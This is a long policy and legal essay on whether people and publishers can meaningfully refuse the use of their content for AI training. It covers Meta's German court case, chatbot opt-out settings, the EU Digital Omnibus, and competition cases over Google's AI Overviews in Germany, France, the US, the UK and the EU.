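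Katrin had until 27 May 2025 to object before the training began. She could object and still keep her account, her friends and her old posts. Objecting took a few minutes with a form, a far smaller burden than a newspaper bears when it uses nosnippet. But she might have missed the notice, especially if she no longer used the account or the email address behind it. An objection after the deadline could only keep her comment out of later training.

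The consumer organisation for North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. It accepted Meta's interest as legitimate, which Taylor Wessing describes as an economic interest in developing and marketing a conversational AI product. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the judges also saw no less intrusive method that would work as well, because training needs large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full.

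The remaining question was how to balance Meta's interests against those of its users. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, a law firm's account of the ruling, identifies two deciding considerations, the training's effect on people and what they could reasonably expect. On the first, the judges thought that disclosure would do little extra harm because anyone could already read the posts. They recognised that AI models carry risks of their own, but gave weight to Meta's steps to remove identifying details and to users' ability to object or to make a post or their whole account private.

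The judges held that people could expect AI training on posts made from 10 June 2024, when Meta announced it. They couldn't establish, in these proceedings, that anyone should have expected it earlier. Katrin could hardly have known in 2015 that her complaint about the pool would help train a chatbot. The judges allowed Meta to use it anyway, because they didn't think her interests outweighed Meta's overall.

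It is odd to give a company credit for an expectation it created by announcing its plan, and the objection to using custom as a baseline applies here too. The announcement helps people who read it before posting decide what to make public, but it does not help with posts they had already written.

The ruling also depended on the posts being public, so it is a poor guide to private messages. Public posts can still contain sensitive information, such as health details, for which the GDPR normally requires explicit consent or another exception. One exception covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves. If Katrin's comment had said that swimming eased her arthritis, the judges would have applied that exception.

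Suppose Katrin's neighbour wrote the sentence about her arthritis instead. Katrin didn't make it public. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges thought, though they weren't entirely sure, that the ban on using such data applies only once the person asks for it to be removed from the post or the training data. On that view, Katrin has to object to a sentence she may not know exists, so people in her position had less opportunity to refuse than anyone else affected by the training.

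The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the Cologne court's decision convincing and in line with the positions of the Irish regulator and the EDPB, which accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests could support AI training in some circumstances. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, gave narrower support, telling the court that he considered it lawful to use what people had published since mid-2024.

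Courts decide injunctions quickly and without fully examining the evidence. The Cologne ruling is final in those urgent proceedings, but it doesn't prevent a full trial, and courts elsewhere in Europe don't have to follow it.

Another disagreement, over combining data across services, may matter more for the largest companies. The consumer organisation argued that Meta was combining data from Facebook and Instagram, for which the DMA requires consent. On a first look, the judges did not think Meta was unlawfully combining data from users' profiles on different services. In October 2025 the Commission and the EDPB published draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together. Digital Watch's *Public consultation* reports that under the draft, gatekeepers need separate consent to combine data across services for AI training and can't rely on legitimate interests.

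Whether Meta needs Katrin's consent depends largely on what "combine" means. Meta may put her Facebook comment and her Instagram captions into the same training set without recording that one person wrote both. If that counts as combining them, Meta needs her consent. If combining requires linking the two accounts, an opt-out may be enough.

### The settings in chatbots

People usually write to a chatbot in private, and may tell it about an illness or a quarrel at work that they wouldn't post about on Facebook. Yet in the autumn of 2025, the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all used some form of opt-out for training on users' conversations.

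In personal ChatGPT accounts, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" was on by default. Users could refuse training by switching it off, and they kept their past conversations. When OpenAI first introduced such a control in April 2023, users who refused training also lost their chat history. The company later separated training from chat history, and Google said in November 2026 that it would do the same for search history.

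In 2025, Google's Gemini app still tied chat history to AI training through a single setting, "Keep Activity", which was on by default for adults. Turning it off kept future chats out of training, except any the user sent to Google as feedback, but it also stopped Gemini from keeping a history of those chats. Someone who used old conversations as notes therefore had to give up a useful feature to refuse training.

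Before August 2025, Anthropic did not train Claude on ordinary consumer chats by default. That month it announced that it would, unless users declined. The switch in the notice was already set to allow training, which made it an opt-out even though existing users had to make a choice by a deadline to keep using Claude. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading the small print agreed to training. Such a click would be comparable to leaving a pre-ticked cookie box checked, which is not valid consent under the GDPR. Users who allowed training also let Anthropic keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

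By default, none of the three companies trained on business customers' conversations. A lawyer who discussed a client through the firm's account was therefore excluded automatically, but had to find a setting to opt out on a personal account. Bargaining power probably explains part of the difference. A company that buys thousands of subscriptions has lawyers who read the terms, and it can switch providers if it dislikes them.

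### What users knew and wanted

Low refusal rates under such settings can't show how many people want the training, for the same reasons as with cookies. Researchers can ask people directly in surveys, but most of the figures come from organisations with a position on the issue. In 2025 noyb, which campaigns against this use of data, commissioned a survey of about 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% said they wanted Meta to use their personal data to train AI.

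That is strong evidence against treating the silent majority as enthusiastic. It is weaker evidence that 93% object, because many people neither want a thing nor much mind it. Someone who would never volunteer her comments might still let Meta use them if it asked, or ask for a small payment. To count those people, a survey would have to offer indifference as an answer and include what people would give up by refusing.

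Specialists also have doubts about the EU's plan to let companies use personal data for AI without consent. The Compliance Institute, a professional body, surveyed 114 senior compliance staff in Ireland's financial sector, and 64% opposed the plan, according to Kitson (2026) in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*. Compliance staff know more about the rules than most users do, but their jobs may give them an interest in strict rules.

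Neither survey shows how many people knew in time that they could object. Smalley reports that many Google users missed the email about their search histories, which suggests that a company can't assume its notice reached everyone.

### Refusing an employer or a school

People who dislike a chatbot's settings can switch to another chatbot more easily than they can leave an employer. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Google had told its American staff that they must let Nayya, an outside company's AI tool for choosing benefits, use their data if they wanted health insurance through Google. After the report, Google said the wording had not reflected its intention and changed it to say that staff could decline without affecting their insurance.

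The tool was meant to give staff personal advice about their benefits. The dispute was not about training, but it shows how much employees can lose by refusing when their employer controls both the tool and the benefit. Under the original wording, an employee with a sick child would probably have agreed whatever she thought of Nayya. Her agreement would have been deliberate and informed, but it would have been almost no evidence of whether she wanted to share the data.

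American employees don't have the GDPR's protection. European regulators have long doubted that employees can freely consent to an employer's use of their data, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer there must usually rely on another legal ground, and the employee's protection then depends on the balance of interests and her right to object.

Pupils can't easily leave their school's platforms either. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's federation of teachers' unions, urged governments to reject the proposed EU rule on AI training because it would open students' and teachers' data to technology companies. A 14-year-old whose school sets homework on a platform didn't choose it and can't avoid it without missing the homework. A right to object would protect her only if the school let her object without falling behind.

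### The EU's plan to write the opt-out into law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the argument about legal grounds through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, though they would still have had to weigh those interests against other people's. According to EAIF (2026), companies could not have overridden the accompanying right to object. Katrin could have objected without giving a reason, and Meta could not have refused by citing compelling grounds.

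National governments at first opposed the new article, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026. The EU's data protection authorities, by contrast, had supported it on condition that it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe. The governments' draft would have recognised legitimate interests for AI only in a recital, an explanatory passage with less legal force.

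Companies objected that a recital would not give them enough certainty. In the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the Hungarian trade body IVSZ, they warned in September that courts and regulators in different countries would interpret it differently. They argued that small firms already face long and costly legal assessments that discourage them from building AI products in Europe. This is a fair reason to prefer a clear rule to a series of rulings like the one in Cologne, but a rule requiring consent would also be clear.

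The governments then reversed course. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents them, announced a negotiating position that restores the article as Article 88bis (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the article would let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, subject to safeguards and the GDPR's existing right to object.

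That existing right is weaker than the one in the Commission's proposal, because a person must normally give reasons based on her own situation and the company can sometimes refuse. The Council therefore kept an opt-out but made it less certain to work. A company could still accept every objection, but the text would not require it to.

The privacy campaigners at noyb call the plan a "digital expropriation". They argue that it would make AI training lawful almost automatically, even with decades-old data from people who were never customers of an AI company, and that its safeguards merely repeat duties companies already have. They seem right about the safeguards, but the claim that training would be lawful almost automatically may go too far, because the article still refers to the part of the GDPR that contains the balancing test, and Cornelißen reads it as keeping that test. Even so, a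 court asked to keep a comment like Katrin's out of a training set would have to start from a law that names AI training as something legitimate interests can justify.

The Council would treat sensitive data more strictly. A training set could contain such data only incidentally, and a company that found it would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would help Katrin if the company found her neighbour's remark about her arthritis, even if she didn't know it was there.

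The Council would require websites to let people refuse cookies with one click, and to wait at least four months before asking again. It dropped the Commission's idea that a browser could refuse on a person's behalf on every website, so people would still have to answer each website's banner separately, though there would be fewer banners.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany's government mainly wanted better protection for trade secrets, not stricter consent, and had earlier proposed exempting some companies from the GDPR altogether. noyb even lists Germany among the countries that supported the change.

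Other governments disliked the AI clause itself. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify their use of real people's data, and that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out one technology in a law meant to cover all technologies.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can start only after that. In October, its two lead negotiators had more than 1,500 amendments to work through. One, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, says there can be no compromises on data protection. The other, Aura Salla of the centre-right, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

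## Competition authorities on the publisher's choice

The GDPR protects personal data but not newspapers' articles, so publishers have mostly taken their complaints about Google to competition authorities. An authority normally asks whether a powerful firm imposed terms without good reason, not whether the publisher consented. This is close to Dougherty's question about who attached a penalty to refusing and whether they were entitled to.

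### When hard terms become an abuse

EU law allows a firm to be dominant but forbids it to abuse its position. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty lists unfair trading conditions as one example of abuse. To prove this kind of abuse, an authority must define a market and show that the firm dominates it, which is rarely difficult for Google search in Europe. The authority must then show that the firm imposed the terms and that they are unfair. The firm can defend its conduct with an objective justification, such as safety or a legal risk.

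Courts have usually decided whether terms are unfair by asking if they go further than the firm's legitimate purpose requires, rather than by applying a numerical threshold. In 1974 the CJEU considered the terms of SABAM, a Belgian society that collected royalties for authors and composers. Members had to hand over all their present and future rights, and SABAM could keep using those rights for five years after a member left. The court held that such a society may abuse its position if it imposes obligations it doesn't strictly need to do its job. SABAM's members had all signed, but a signature is weak evidence that terms are fair when the firm can dictate them.

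An authority that applied this test to the nosnippet tag would ask whether Google needs to use an article in AI answers in order to show an extract from it in the ordinary results. Google showed extracts for more than two decades without AI answers, so it would probably have to rely on its claim that AI is now part of Search.

American law is less favorable to publishers. A monopolist in the United States may generally pay its suppliers as little as it can, provided it doesn't gain or keep its power by harming competition, so a publisher has to prove more than unfairness.

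### Germany: a legal risk as a good reason

VG Media, the collecting society whose members gave Google free licences in 2014, also complained to the Bundeskartellamt. It argued that Google had discriminated against its members by threatening to shorten their listings unless they licensed extracts for free. The authority decided in 2015 not to open formal proceedings.

The Bundeskartellamt held that, because of its market position, Google needs an objective justification for any change to its results that isn't purely about relevance to the search. It found that Google had one, because VG Media was suing it for using extracts and nobody knew how short an extract had to be to fall outside the new press-publisher right. The authority reasoned that even a dominant company doesn't have to accept a considerable risk of damages when the law is unclear. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said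 the dispute was mainly about the scope of the right, which was a question for the civil courts.

The Bundeskartellamt also warned Google that completely removing individual publishers from its search results could break competition law. Google could therefore stop showing a publisher's extracts, but might have to keep linking to its pages.

If Google needs a reason to treat a publisher worse than relevance alone would justify, a search listing isn't purely a favour. Publishers would then have some claim to an ordinary listing, and Google couldn't simply use no listing at all as the baseline. The same principle would make it hard for Google to defend shortening a publisher's listing because the publisher had refused AI answers. Google couldn't cite the legal risk that excused it in 2015, because a publisher that objects only to AI isn't threatening to sue over the extract.

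The German reasoning is incomplete, though, because the risk of a lawsuit explains why Google wouldn't show extracts without a licence but not why the licence had to be free.

### France: negotiating under a threat

France was the first country to adopt the EU's new press-publisher right, in a law that took effect in October 2019. A month earlier, Google announced that it would stop showing extracts and images from French news sites unless the publishers let it use them for free. Most publishers agreed, as most German ones had.

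Three organisations, including the magazine publishers' union SEPM and the news agency AFP, complained about Google to the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority. In April 2020 it decided that Google had probably abused its dominant position. Publishers could not do without their extracts in search results, since search engines supplied between 26% and 90% of the traffic to the 32 press titles that provided figures. The Autorité found that, despite a law meant to get publishers paid, nearly all of them had granted Google licences without negotiation or payment, and that these licences let Google use more of their content than before.

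The Autorité ordered Google to negotiate in good faith with any publisher that asked, and to make the payments cover the period since the law took effect. During the talks, Google also could not change how it indexed, ranked or displayed the publisher's content. Under this order, a publisher could turn down an offer and keep its extract, which no German publisher had been able to do. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld most of the order that October.

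In July 2021 the Autorité fined Google €500 million for disobeying its order on negotiations with publishers. Google had tried to make the talks part of a deal for Showcase, a new news product, so publishers couldn't get a separate price for the use of their extracts. In June 2022 Google made binding commitments for five years, including a promise to negotiate under the supervision of an independent monitor. The Autorité then closed the case.

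Google broke some of those commitments, and in March 2024 the Autorité fined it another €250 million. In one breach, Google trained Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, on articles from publishers and news agencies without telling them or the Autorité. Until it introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, Google also gave publishers no way to keep their articles out of Bard without affecting how they appeared in Search, Discover and Google News. In the Autorité's view, this tied AI use to the display of news and weakened the publishers in their negotiations over payment. Google agreed not to contest the facts, but called the fine disproportionate.

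The Autorité objected to Google's silence and to the missing opt-out, both of which breached promises Google had made. It didn't decide whether the press-publisher right covers AI training.

### Why the two authorities disagreed

Google did much the same thing in both countries, but the circumstances and the legal questions were different.

| | Germany, 2015 | France, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose listings Google planned to shorten | Those of publishers represented by the society that was suing it | Those of any publisher that refused a free licence |
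| Main complaint | Discrimination | Unfair terms, discrimination and evasion of the new law |
| State of the law | Unclear how long a free extract could be | A new right based on an EU directive, with criteria for payment |
| What the authority had to decide | Whether to open formal proceedings | Whether abuse was likely and the harm urgent |
| Result | No proceedings | An order to negotiate |

The most important difference is that the German authority asked whether Google could stop showing extracts, while the French authority asked whether Google could insist on paying nothing for them. Legal risk is a good reason to stop showing extracts but not to insist on paying nothing, because Google could have removed the risk by agreeing on a price.

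French lawmakers had also made the second question easier to ask, because their law set out what payment should depend on, such as the publisher's investment and the platform's use of its articles. A blanket price of zero therefore looked like an attempt to avoid the law. The German law gave publishers a right to refuse but left them to establish its value themselves.

The French case is a weaker precedent than the fines suggest, because Google paid the €750 million for disobeying an order and breaking promises. In 2020 the Autorité found only that abuse was likely, which is enough for an urgent order. It closed the case two years later without a final ruling on whether the free licences were abusive. The German authority found only that Google had a reason for what it did, not that publishers had freely agreed to anything.

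### The American search case

In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington, Amit Mehta, found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The case was about contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, but the remedies trial the following spring also produced evidence about opt-outs.

Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified that publishers' opt-outs from AI training didn't bind all of Google. DeepMind, which builds Gemini, left out those publishers' articles, but Google's search division could train the same model further on them for use in Search, including AI Overviews. An internal document showed that DeepMind had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens (small pieces of text) because publishers had opted out.

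This undermines consent more than a costly opt-out does. An editor who blocked Google-Extended in 2024 had clearly refused training and may reasonably have thought nothing more was needed. Simmons's conditions deal with people who stay silent, but these publishers had explicitly refused, and Google had defined their refusal more narrowly than many of them realised. Google has since extended the control to training for its AI search answers.

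The US Justice Department and the states that sued with it asked Mehta to let publishers stay in Google Search while keeping their content out of Google's AI products. Digiday reports that they also wanted to ban Google from signing exclusive content deals with publishers. In September 2025 Mehta imposed six-year remedies that included limits on how Google promotes its AI products, but according to Digiday, website owners got "no new say" over how Google uses their content. Courts normally design a remedy to undo the violation they found, and the violation in this case, Google's default contracts, had little to do with how Google treated publishers.

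The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) set out the remedies in a judgment that December, and both sides have appealed. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, they asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026.

### "Coercive or not"

Publishers also sued Google themselves, and their cases went to the same judge. Helena World Chronicle, which runs two local news sites in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers, a Mississippi-based company with 22 sites, argued that Google used its search monopoly to get their news without paying. They had almost no alternative to Google, as the next two search engines supplied only 0.17% and 0.15% of Emmerich's search traffic. The publishers also said that a publisher could refuse AI training or grounding only by losing its place near the top of the results.

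Mehta dismissed the suit in March 2026 in a *Memorandum Opinion* of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so he didn't decide whether Google penalised publishers that refused. He held that the publishers had suffered the wrong kind of harm, because American antitrust law compensates people for harm from reduced competition in the market where the violation took place. He did not accept that news sites take part in the search market, either as suppliers of content to Google's index or as buyers of its traffic.

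The publishers also accused Google of tying. American courts use the term more narrowly than economists do, to mean that a seller makes its customers buy a second product to get the first. Newspapers are supplying a product to Google, not buying a second one from it. Press Gazette quotes Mehta as concluding, "Coercive or not, this is simply not a tying arrangement". He also held that Google Search and AI Overviews aren't the separate products that a tie requires.

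Penske Media and Chegg relied on reciprocal dealing, a theory that fits the facts better. The Columbia Journalism Review explains that the term means requiring a customer to provide something in return for a service, in this case content for AI Overviews in return for a place in search results. Penske defended the theory in its February 2026 *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint*. Google replied that it had no duty to index publishers' content on the terms they preferred.

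Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September. Reciprocal dealing requires an agreement, and he found that the publishers had described only an expectation that Google would send them readers if they made their content freely available. Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, quotes the ruling: "It is simply how a general search engine works." 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, reports for a Japanese media-industry site that the claim that Google was trying to monopolise another market failed because the companies had defined that market too vaguely, and that the judge didn't consider their state-law claims.

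Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* that Judge Mehta wrote he wasn't "unsympathetic" to creators whose work Google reuses without paying, but that antitrust law can't do lawmakers' job. Chegg and Penske could appeal, and the ruling doesn't decide whether Google infringed their copyright.

The finding that there was no agreement somewhat weakens publishers' claim that they receive a search listing in exchange for their content, but it also makes it harder for Google to say that publishers accepted AI answers as part of a bargain. Google would have to argue that a publisher gives permission just by leaving its site open to Googlebot, which is the inference from silence that Simmons's conditions are meant to test.

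### Britain: a rule made in advance

Under a 2024 law, Britain's CMA can give a firm "strategic market status" and then set rules for its conduct, without having to prove that the firm abused its position. It gave Google this status in general search in October 2025, and on 3 June 2026 it imposed the rule about publishers' content.

The CMA was concerned that publishers had too little choice over whether Google used their content in generative AI and knew too little about how it did so. It was also concerned that Google didn't credit them well enough when their content appeared in an answer. The rule is meant to let publishers make "properly informed and meaningful decisions" about dealing with Google.

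The CMA's rule requires Google to let publishers withhold content from both training and grounding, inside Search and outside it. The January draft didn't cover fine-tuning of the models behind AI search answers. Many respondents warned that Google could get round a refusal of grounding by fine-tuning its models on the same articles. Google objected that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost traffic. It also said that withholding articles could harm publishers, because the same models help it judge how relevant those articles are to a search. The CMA thought Google could manage that risk and added fine-tuning to the rule. Google then said it didn't expect to need an extra control.

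The rule also forbids Google to undermine a refusal by ranking the publisher lower or displaying its content differently in ordinary results. Some publishers might still worry that Google would punish them in another country for opting out in Britain, so the CMA added a provision against that. The Bundeskartellamt accepted a shorter listing because Google had a reason for it. The British rule goes much further by entitling a British publisher that refuses AI to keep its full listing, which makes the full listing the baseline for results shown in Britain.

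But the ban covers only results "outside of search generative AI features", so it may not help a publisher that opts out and loses its place in a Top Stories row inside an AI Overview.

Publishers anywhere in the world can use the rule, but it covers only what Google shows to users in the UK. The CMA wanted all publishers competing for UK readers to have the same options, partly so that those opting out wouldn't lose readers to rivals that couldn't opt out.

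### Single pages and open datasets

Google resisted controls for individual pages. It told the CMA that such controls would force it to crawl pages repeatedly, at a cost to itself and to publishers, and would give users an inconsistent experience. The CMA had seen no evidence of extra crawling and noted that Google already offers page-level settings for other purposes. Google later accepted that it could build the controls in nine months.

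Page-level controls make refusal easier because a publisher no longer has to put the whole site at risk. Suppose a newspaper's recipes get half their readers from AI answers, while its investigations get almost none. If the only control covered the whole site, the editor would probably leave everything in, but page-level controls let her withhold the investigations and lose few readers. The CMA expects this to help publishers who can withdraw some of their content, but not all of it, without serious harm. It also expects the controls to give Google more reason to make staying in worthwhile.

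The rule bars Google from paying another company to crawl a website that has opted out, but it makes an exception for open datasets, which are collections of text that anyone may download. If the newspaper's report on the swimming pool ends up in one, Google may train on that copy even if the newspaper has opted out. Many respondents objected that some of these datasets are of doubtful legality. The CMA replied that its rule is about content Google collects by crawling the web, and that open datasets are available to everybody. The exception is reasonable in a rule about Google's advantage over its competitors, but it is harder to defend as a way of respecting a refusal, because an editor who refuses training presumably means to refuse it wherever Google finds the text.

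Google also complained that the rule could put it under heavier restrictions than its closest AI rivals. That is true, but those rivals don't control most of a newspaper's search traffic, so an editor can refuse them without risking that traffic.

Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until March 2027 to add the page-level controls. It must report to the CMA every six months in the first year and normally once a year after that. The reports must include data on how many publishers use each control, which until now outsiders such as Liu could only estimate. The CMA expects Google to publish a summary or a version without confidential details, but the published version may leave out those data.

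### Free to refuse, but unable to

Some respondents, including Cohen and Davies, told the CMA that publishers might feel unable to use the controls however well they worked. They argued that AI Overviews are so prominent on the results page, and users rely on them so much, that publishers can't risk being left out. Some added that the rule therefore wouldn't get publishers a fair price. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, and the consumer group Which? wanted the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms.

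A ban on penalties can't resolve this objection. A publisher that withholds its articles loses its links in AI answers because of the system Google has built and because other publishers still let Google use their articles, not because Google adds a penalty.

The CMA acknowledged the respondents' concerns, particularly after Google's announcement in May that it would build AI further into Search, but replied that the rule would still help to correct the imbalance in bargaining power. It promised to watch closely whether publishers could get fair payment and, "if needed", to bring forward work on further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

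The CMA is right in principle about bargaining power, as the earlier example showed. But Google loses little when one newspaper leaves, and hardly any have left so far.

The promise has no deadline, and the CMA hasn't said what result would lead it to act. It plans to look at which kinds of publishers use the controls, what prevents others from using them, publishers' traffic, and any deals they make with Google. Payments would be better evidence than usage figures alone. If Google started paying ordinary local papers as well as the roughly hundred publishers it has reportedly invited to a trial, that would suggest the right to refuse had given them some bargaining power. The respondents' objection would look much stronger if publishers stayed in, complained and received nothing.

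The CMA also left the default unchanged, so a British publisher that does nothing is still included in AI Overviews. In response to calls for an opt-in, the CMA said that its rule deals with Google's power in search and that copyright policy is a matter for the government. The rule makes it easier for publishers to refuse, but it does not mean that those who stay silent have agreed.

### The European Commission's investigation

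On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation under Article 102 into Google's use of online content for AI. It is looking at whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers by using their articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and by letting them refuse only if they give up their place in Search.

It is also looking at YouTube, which Google owns. People who upload videos there have to let Google use them, including for AI training, without being paid for it. YouTube's rules also stop rival AI companies from using the same videos. A woman who earns her living from cookery videos is in a worse position than a newspaper in Search, because she can't keep her videos on YouTube but out of Google's models, and if she moves to another site she leaves her subscribers behind.

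The publishers' half of the case changed when Google introduced its opt-out switch for AI search. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the switch in the summer of 2026, with answers due by 28 August. The switch became available to every website three days after that deadline. Most publishers therefore had to assess a control they hadn't yet been able to try, without any data on clicks from AI answers. Their replies can show what they feared or intended, but what they have done since is better evidence of whether the switch is useful.

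French publishers faced the problem later than most because Google launched AI Overviews in France only on 22 July 2026. Within three weeks, the daily newspapers had complained to the Autorité (Euronews, *Google AI summaries*, 2026). They wanted it to make Google pay for the summaries (Stanciuc, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, 2026).

On 29 October five other French organisations announced a complaint to the European Commission. They represent magazines, specialist titles, independent news sites, other online publishers and digital marketing firms, and call themselves the largest coalition of French website publishers ever to bring such a case. One of them, SEPM, was also among the complainants in 2019. They say publishers depend heavily on Google to reach readers, while Google uses their content "without any transparency or effective control" in features likely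 to replace visits to their sites (quotation translated by Rijo, 2026, in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

By then, French publishers had had the switch for two months. The organisations may think the switch is ineffective because opting out alone doesn't bring readers back, or because it covers all of Google's AI search features together. They don't explain why in their public statement. Rijo notes that the statement contains no traffic figures or names of member companies, and that the complaint itself is unpublished.

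The Commission will have to decide what counts as being able to refuse. If a publisher only needs to be able to leave AI answers and keep its ordinary listing, Google may have largely fixed the problem since the end of August, though it could still be liable for its earlier conduct. If a publisher must also be able to leave without losing readers to rivals that stay, the switch is not enough, and an unfair-terms case would have to focus on payment, as it did in France. The Commission has no legal deadline. If it finds an abuse, it can order Google to change its conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

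## What meaningful consent would require

A newspaper that uses Google's August switch keeps its snippet but can lose its links in AI answers, so it needs a remedy for the benefits it loses by refusing. Katrin could refuse Meta's AI training only if she saw the notice in time, so she needed an easier way to refuse.

### Separate controls or separate crawlers

A website loses less by refusing AI if the refusal affects nothing else. Google can separate AI from search by offering controls that limit how it uses a page after Googlebot has copied it. It can also use a second crawler that collects pages only for AI. A newspaper could then block the AI crawler and still let Googlebot keep its ordinary search listing up to date.

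Many publishers told the CMA that they would prefer Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. Crawler visits appear in a website's own records, so a publisher could see how often Google collected its pages for AI, and could block that crawler at the server instead of trusting Google to obey a setting. The CMA judged separate crawlers and a setting comparably effective. Even with separate crawlers, Google could pass articles from its search index to its AI systems, so either approach would require someone to check what Google does internally.

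The CMA decided against requiring a second Google crawler because of the cost. Publishers argued that Google already runs several crawlers, and a trade association pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI keep theirs separate. The CMA replied that Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, while Google's image crawler made 3.3% and its other crawlers 4.3%, so a second crawler for the whole web would be a much bigger undertaking than Google's existing extra ones. It would cost very little per website, but the total across Google's index would be large. The CMA relied partly on Google's own estimates, which several respondents distrusted, but used them only as a rough guide.

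Choosing controls seems reasonable given those costs, but it makes inspection more important, because publishers can't see whether Google follows them. Several respondents wanted an independent audit at the start. The CMA decided to begin with Google's own plans and reports, but it can still commission an outside expert if it becomes concerned.

The controls also have to cover things publishers understand. Cooper and Arnao (2026), in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services*, a response from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue that "training" and "grounding" have no clear boundary. If Google fetches the pool story to answer one question, then stores it and uses it again for another, it is unclear whether the later use is still grounding. They would rather let publishers control results they can see, such as whether Google may quote an article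 word for word, how much it may quote and whether it must link back. An editor could then allow a link with 30 quoted words and forbid a paraphrase.

An editor can't tell from visible results whether Google trained on an article, and Cooper and Arnao accept that controls over training may need far closer oversight. They also cite an internal Google presentation from 2024 that recommended combining several uses in one control, and withholding control over grounding so that Google could make money from it later. That is a good reason not to let Google alone decide how to separate one use from another.

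The best objection to finer controls is that they confuse people, but a single main switch with optional settings beneath it would keep the choice simple for a village football club and still give a national newspaper detailed control. DMG Media told the CMA that publishers need a separate choice about AI Mode because they may feel they have to be in AI Overviews, which are prominent on the results page. Google replied that users move between the two as if they were one feature. The CMA chose simplicity.

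Separation protects the snippet and the search listing, but it doesn't help people who have never heard of the controls, and it doesn't change the publishers' dilemma.

### Asking first

An opt-in removes the effort of refusing, because anyone who does nothing has refused, and nobody has to guess what silence meant. Chi Onwurah, a British MP, proposed an opt-in for individuals in September 2026. *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* describes Onwurah's bill, which would ban companies from making a "digital twin", a computer model that simulates a person's appearance or thinking, without that person's explicit consent. Children under 13 couldn't consent. Onwurah introduced the bill under a procedure that gives an MP ten minutes to present an idea and rarely produces a law.

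An opt-in does little by itself if people still lose too much by refusing, as German publishers did with Google News and readers do at cookie walls. If Google replaced its switch with a box labelled "allow AI answers or lose your snippet", most newspapers that depend on search would tick it. Onwurah's bill partly avoids this problem because it uses the GDPR's definition of consent, which requires consent to be freely given.

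For a newspaper with lawyers, a ban on penalties therefore matters more than the default. The default matters more for Katrin, because Meta wouldn't have penalised her for objecting, but she had to know there was something to object to.

Supporters of opt-outs can fairly object that an opt-in counts people who are willing but silent as refusers. A company that can reach people can fix this by asking them to choose between two equally prominent buttons, with neither preselected. Google could do that the next time a site owner opens Search Console. But it can't ask the many owners who have no account, and any default will be wrong for some of them.

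### Europe's copyright opt-out

EU copyright law already has an opt-out that covers much of AI training. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse large amounts of material for patterns (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The permission doesn't apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right, and for online material the owner should do so in a machine-readable form. A company that relies on Article 4 has permission from the law, so it doesn't need to claim that the owner consented. The same is true of legitimate interests under the GDPR.

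A German case shows how easily such a refusal can fail. A photographer sued LAION, which compiles free datasets for AI, for copying one of his pictures from an agency's website whose terms barred automated programs. Hamburg's higher regional court ruled against him in December 2025, partly because he hadn't shown that software in 2021 could read and act on a reservation written in ordinary language. A month earlier, however, a Munich court had held that the exception in Article 4 didn't cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could repeat.

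The CJEU is now considering its first case about generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles in 2023 and 2024. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges a proposed answer, which doesn't bind them. According to the CJEU's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), he considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles, but he added that the exception generally allows training.

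He was stricter about answers. A chatbot may infringe a publisher's right if it bypasses a paywall or another effective barrier to fetch an article, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. But the right doesn't protect facts, so Gemini could tell people in its own words that the pool will close in June.

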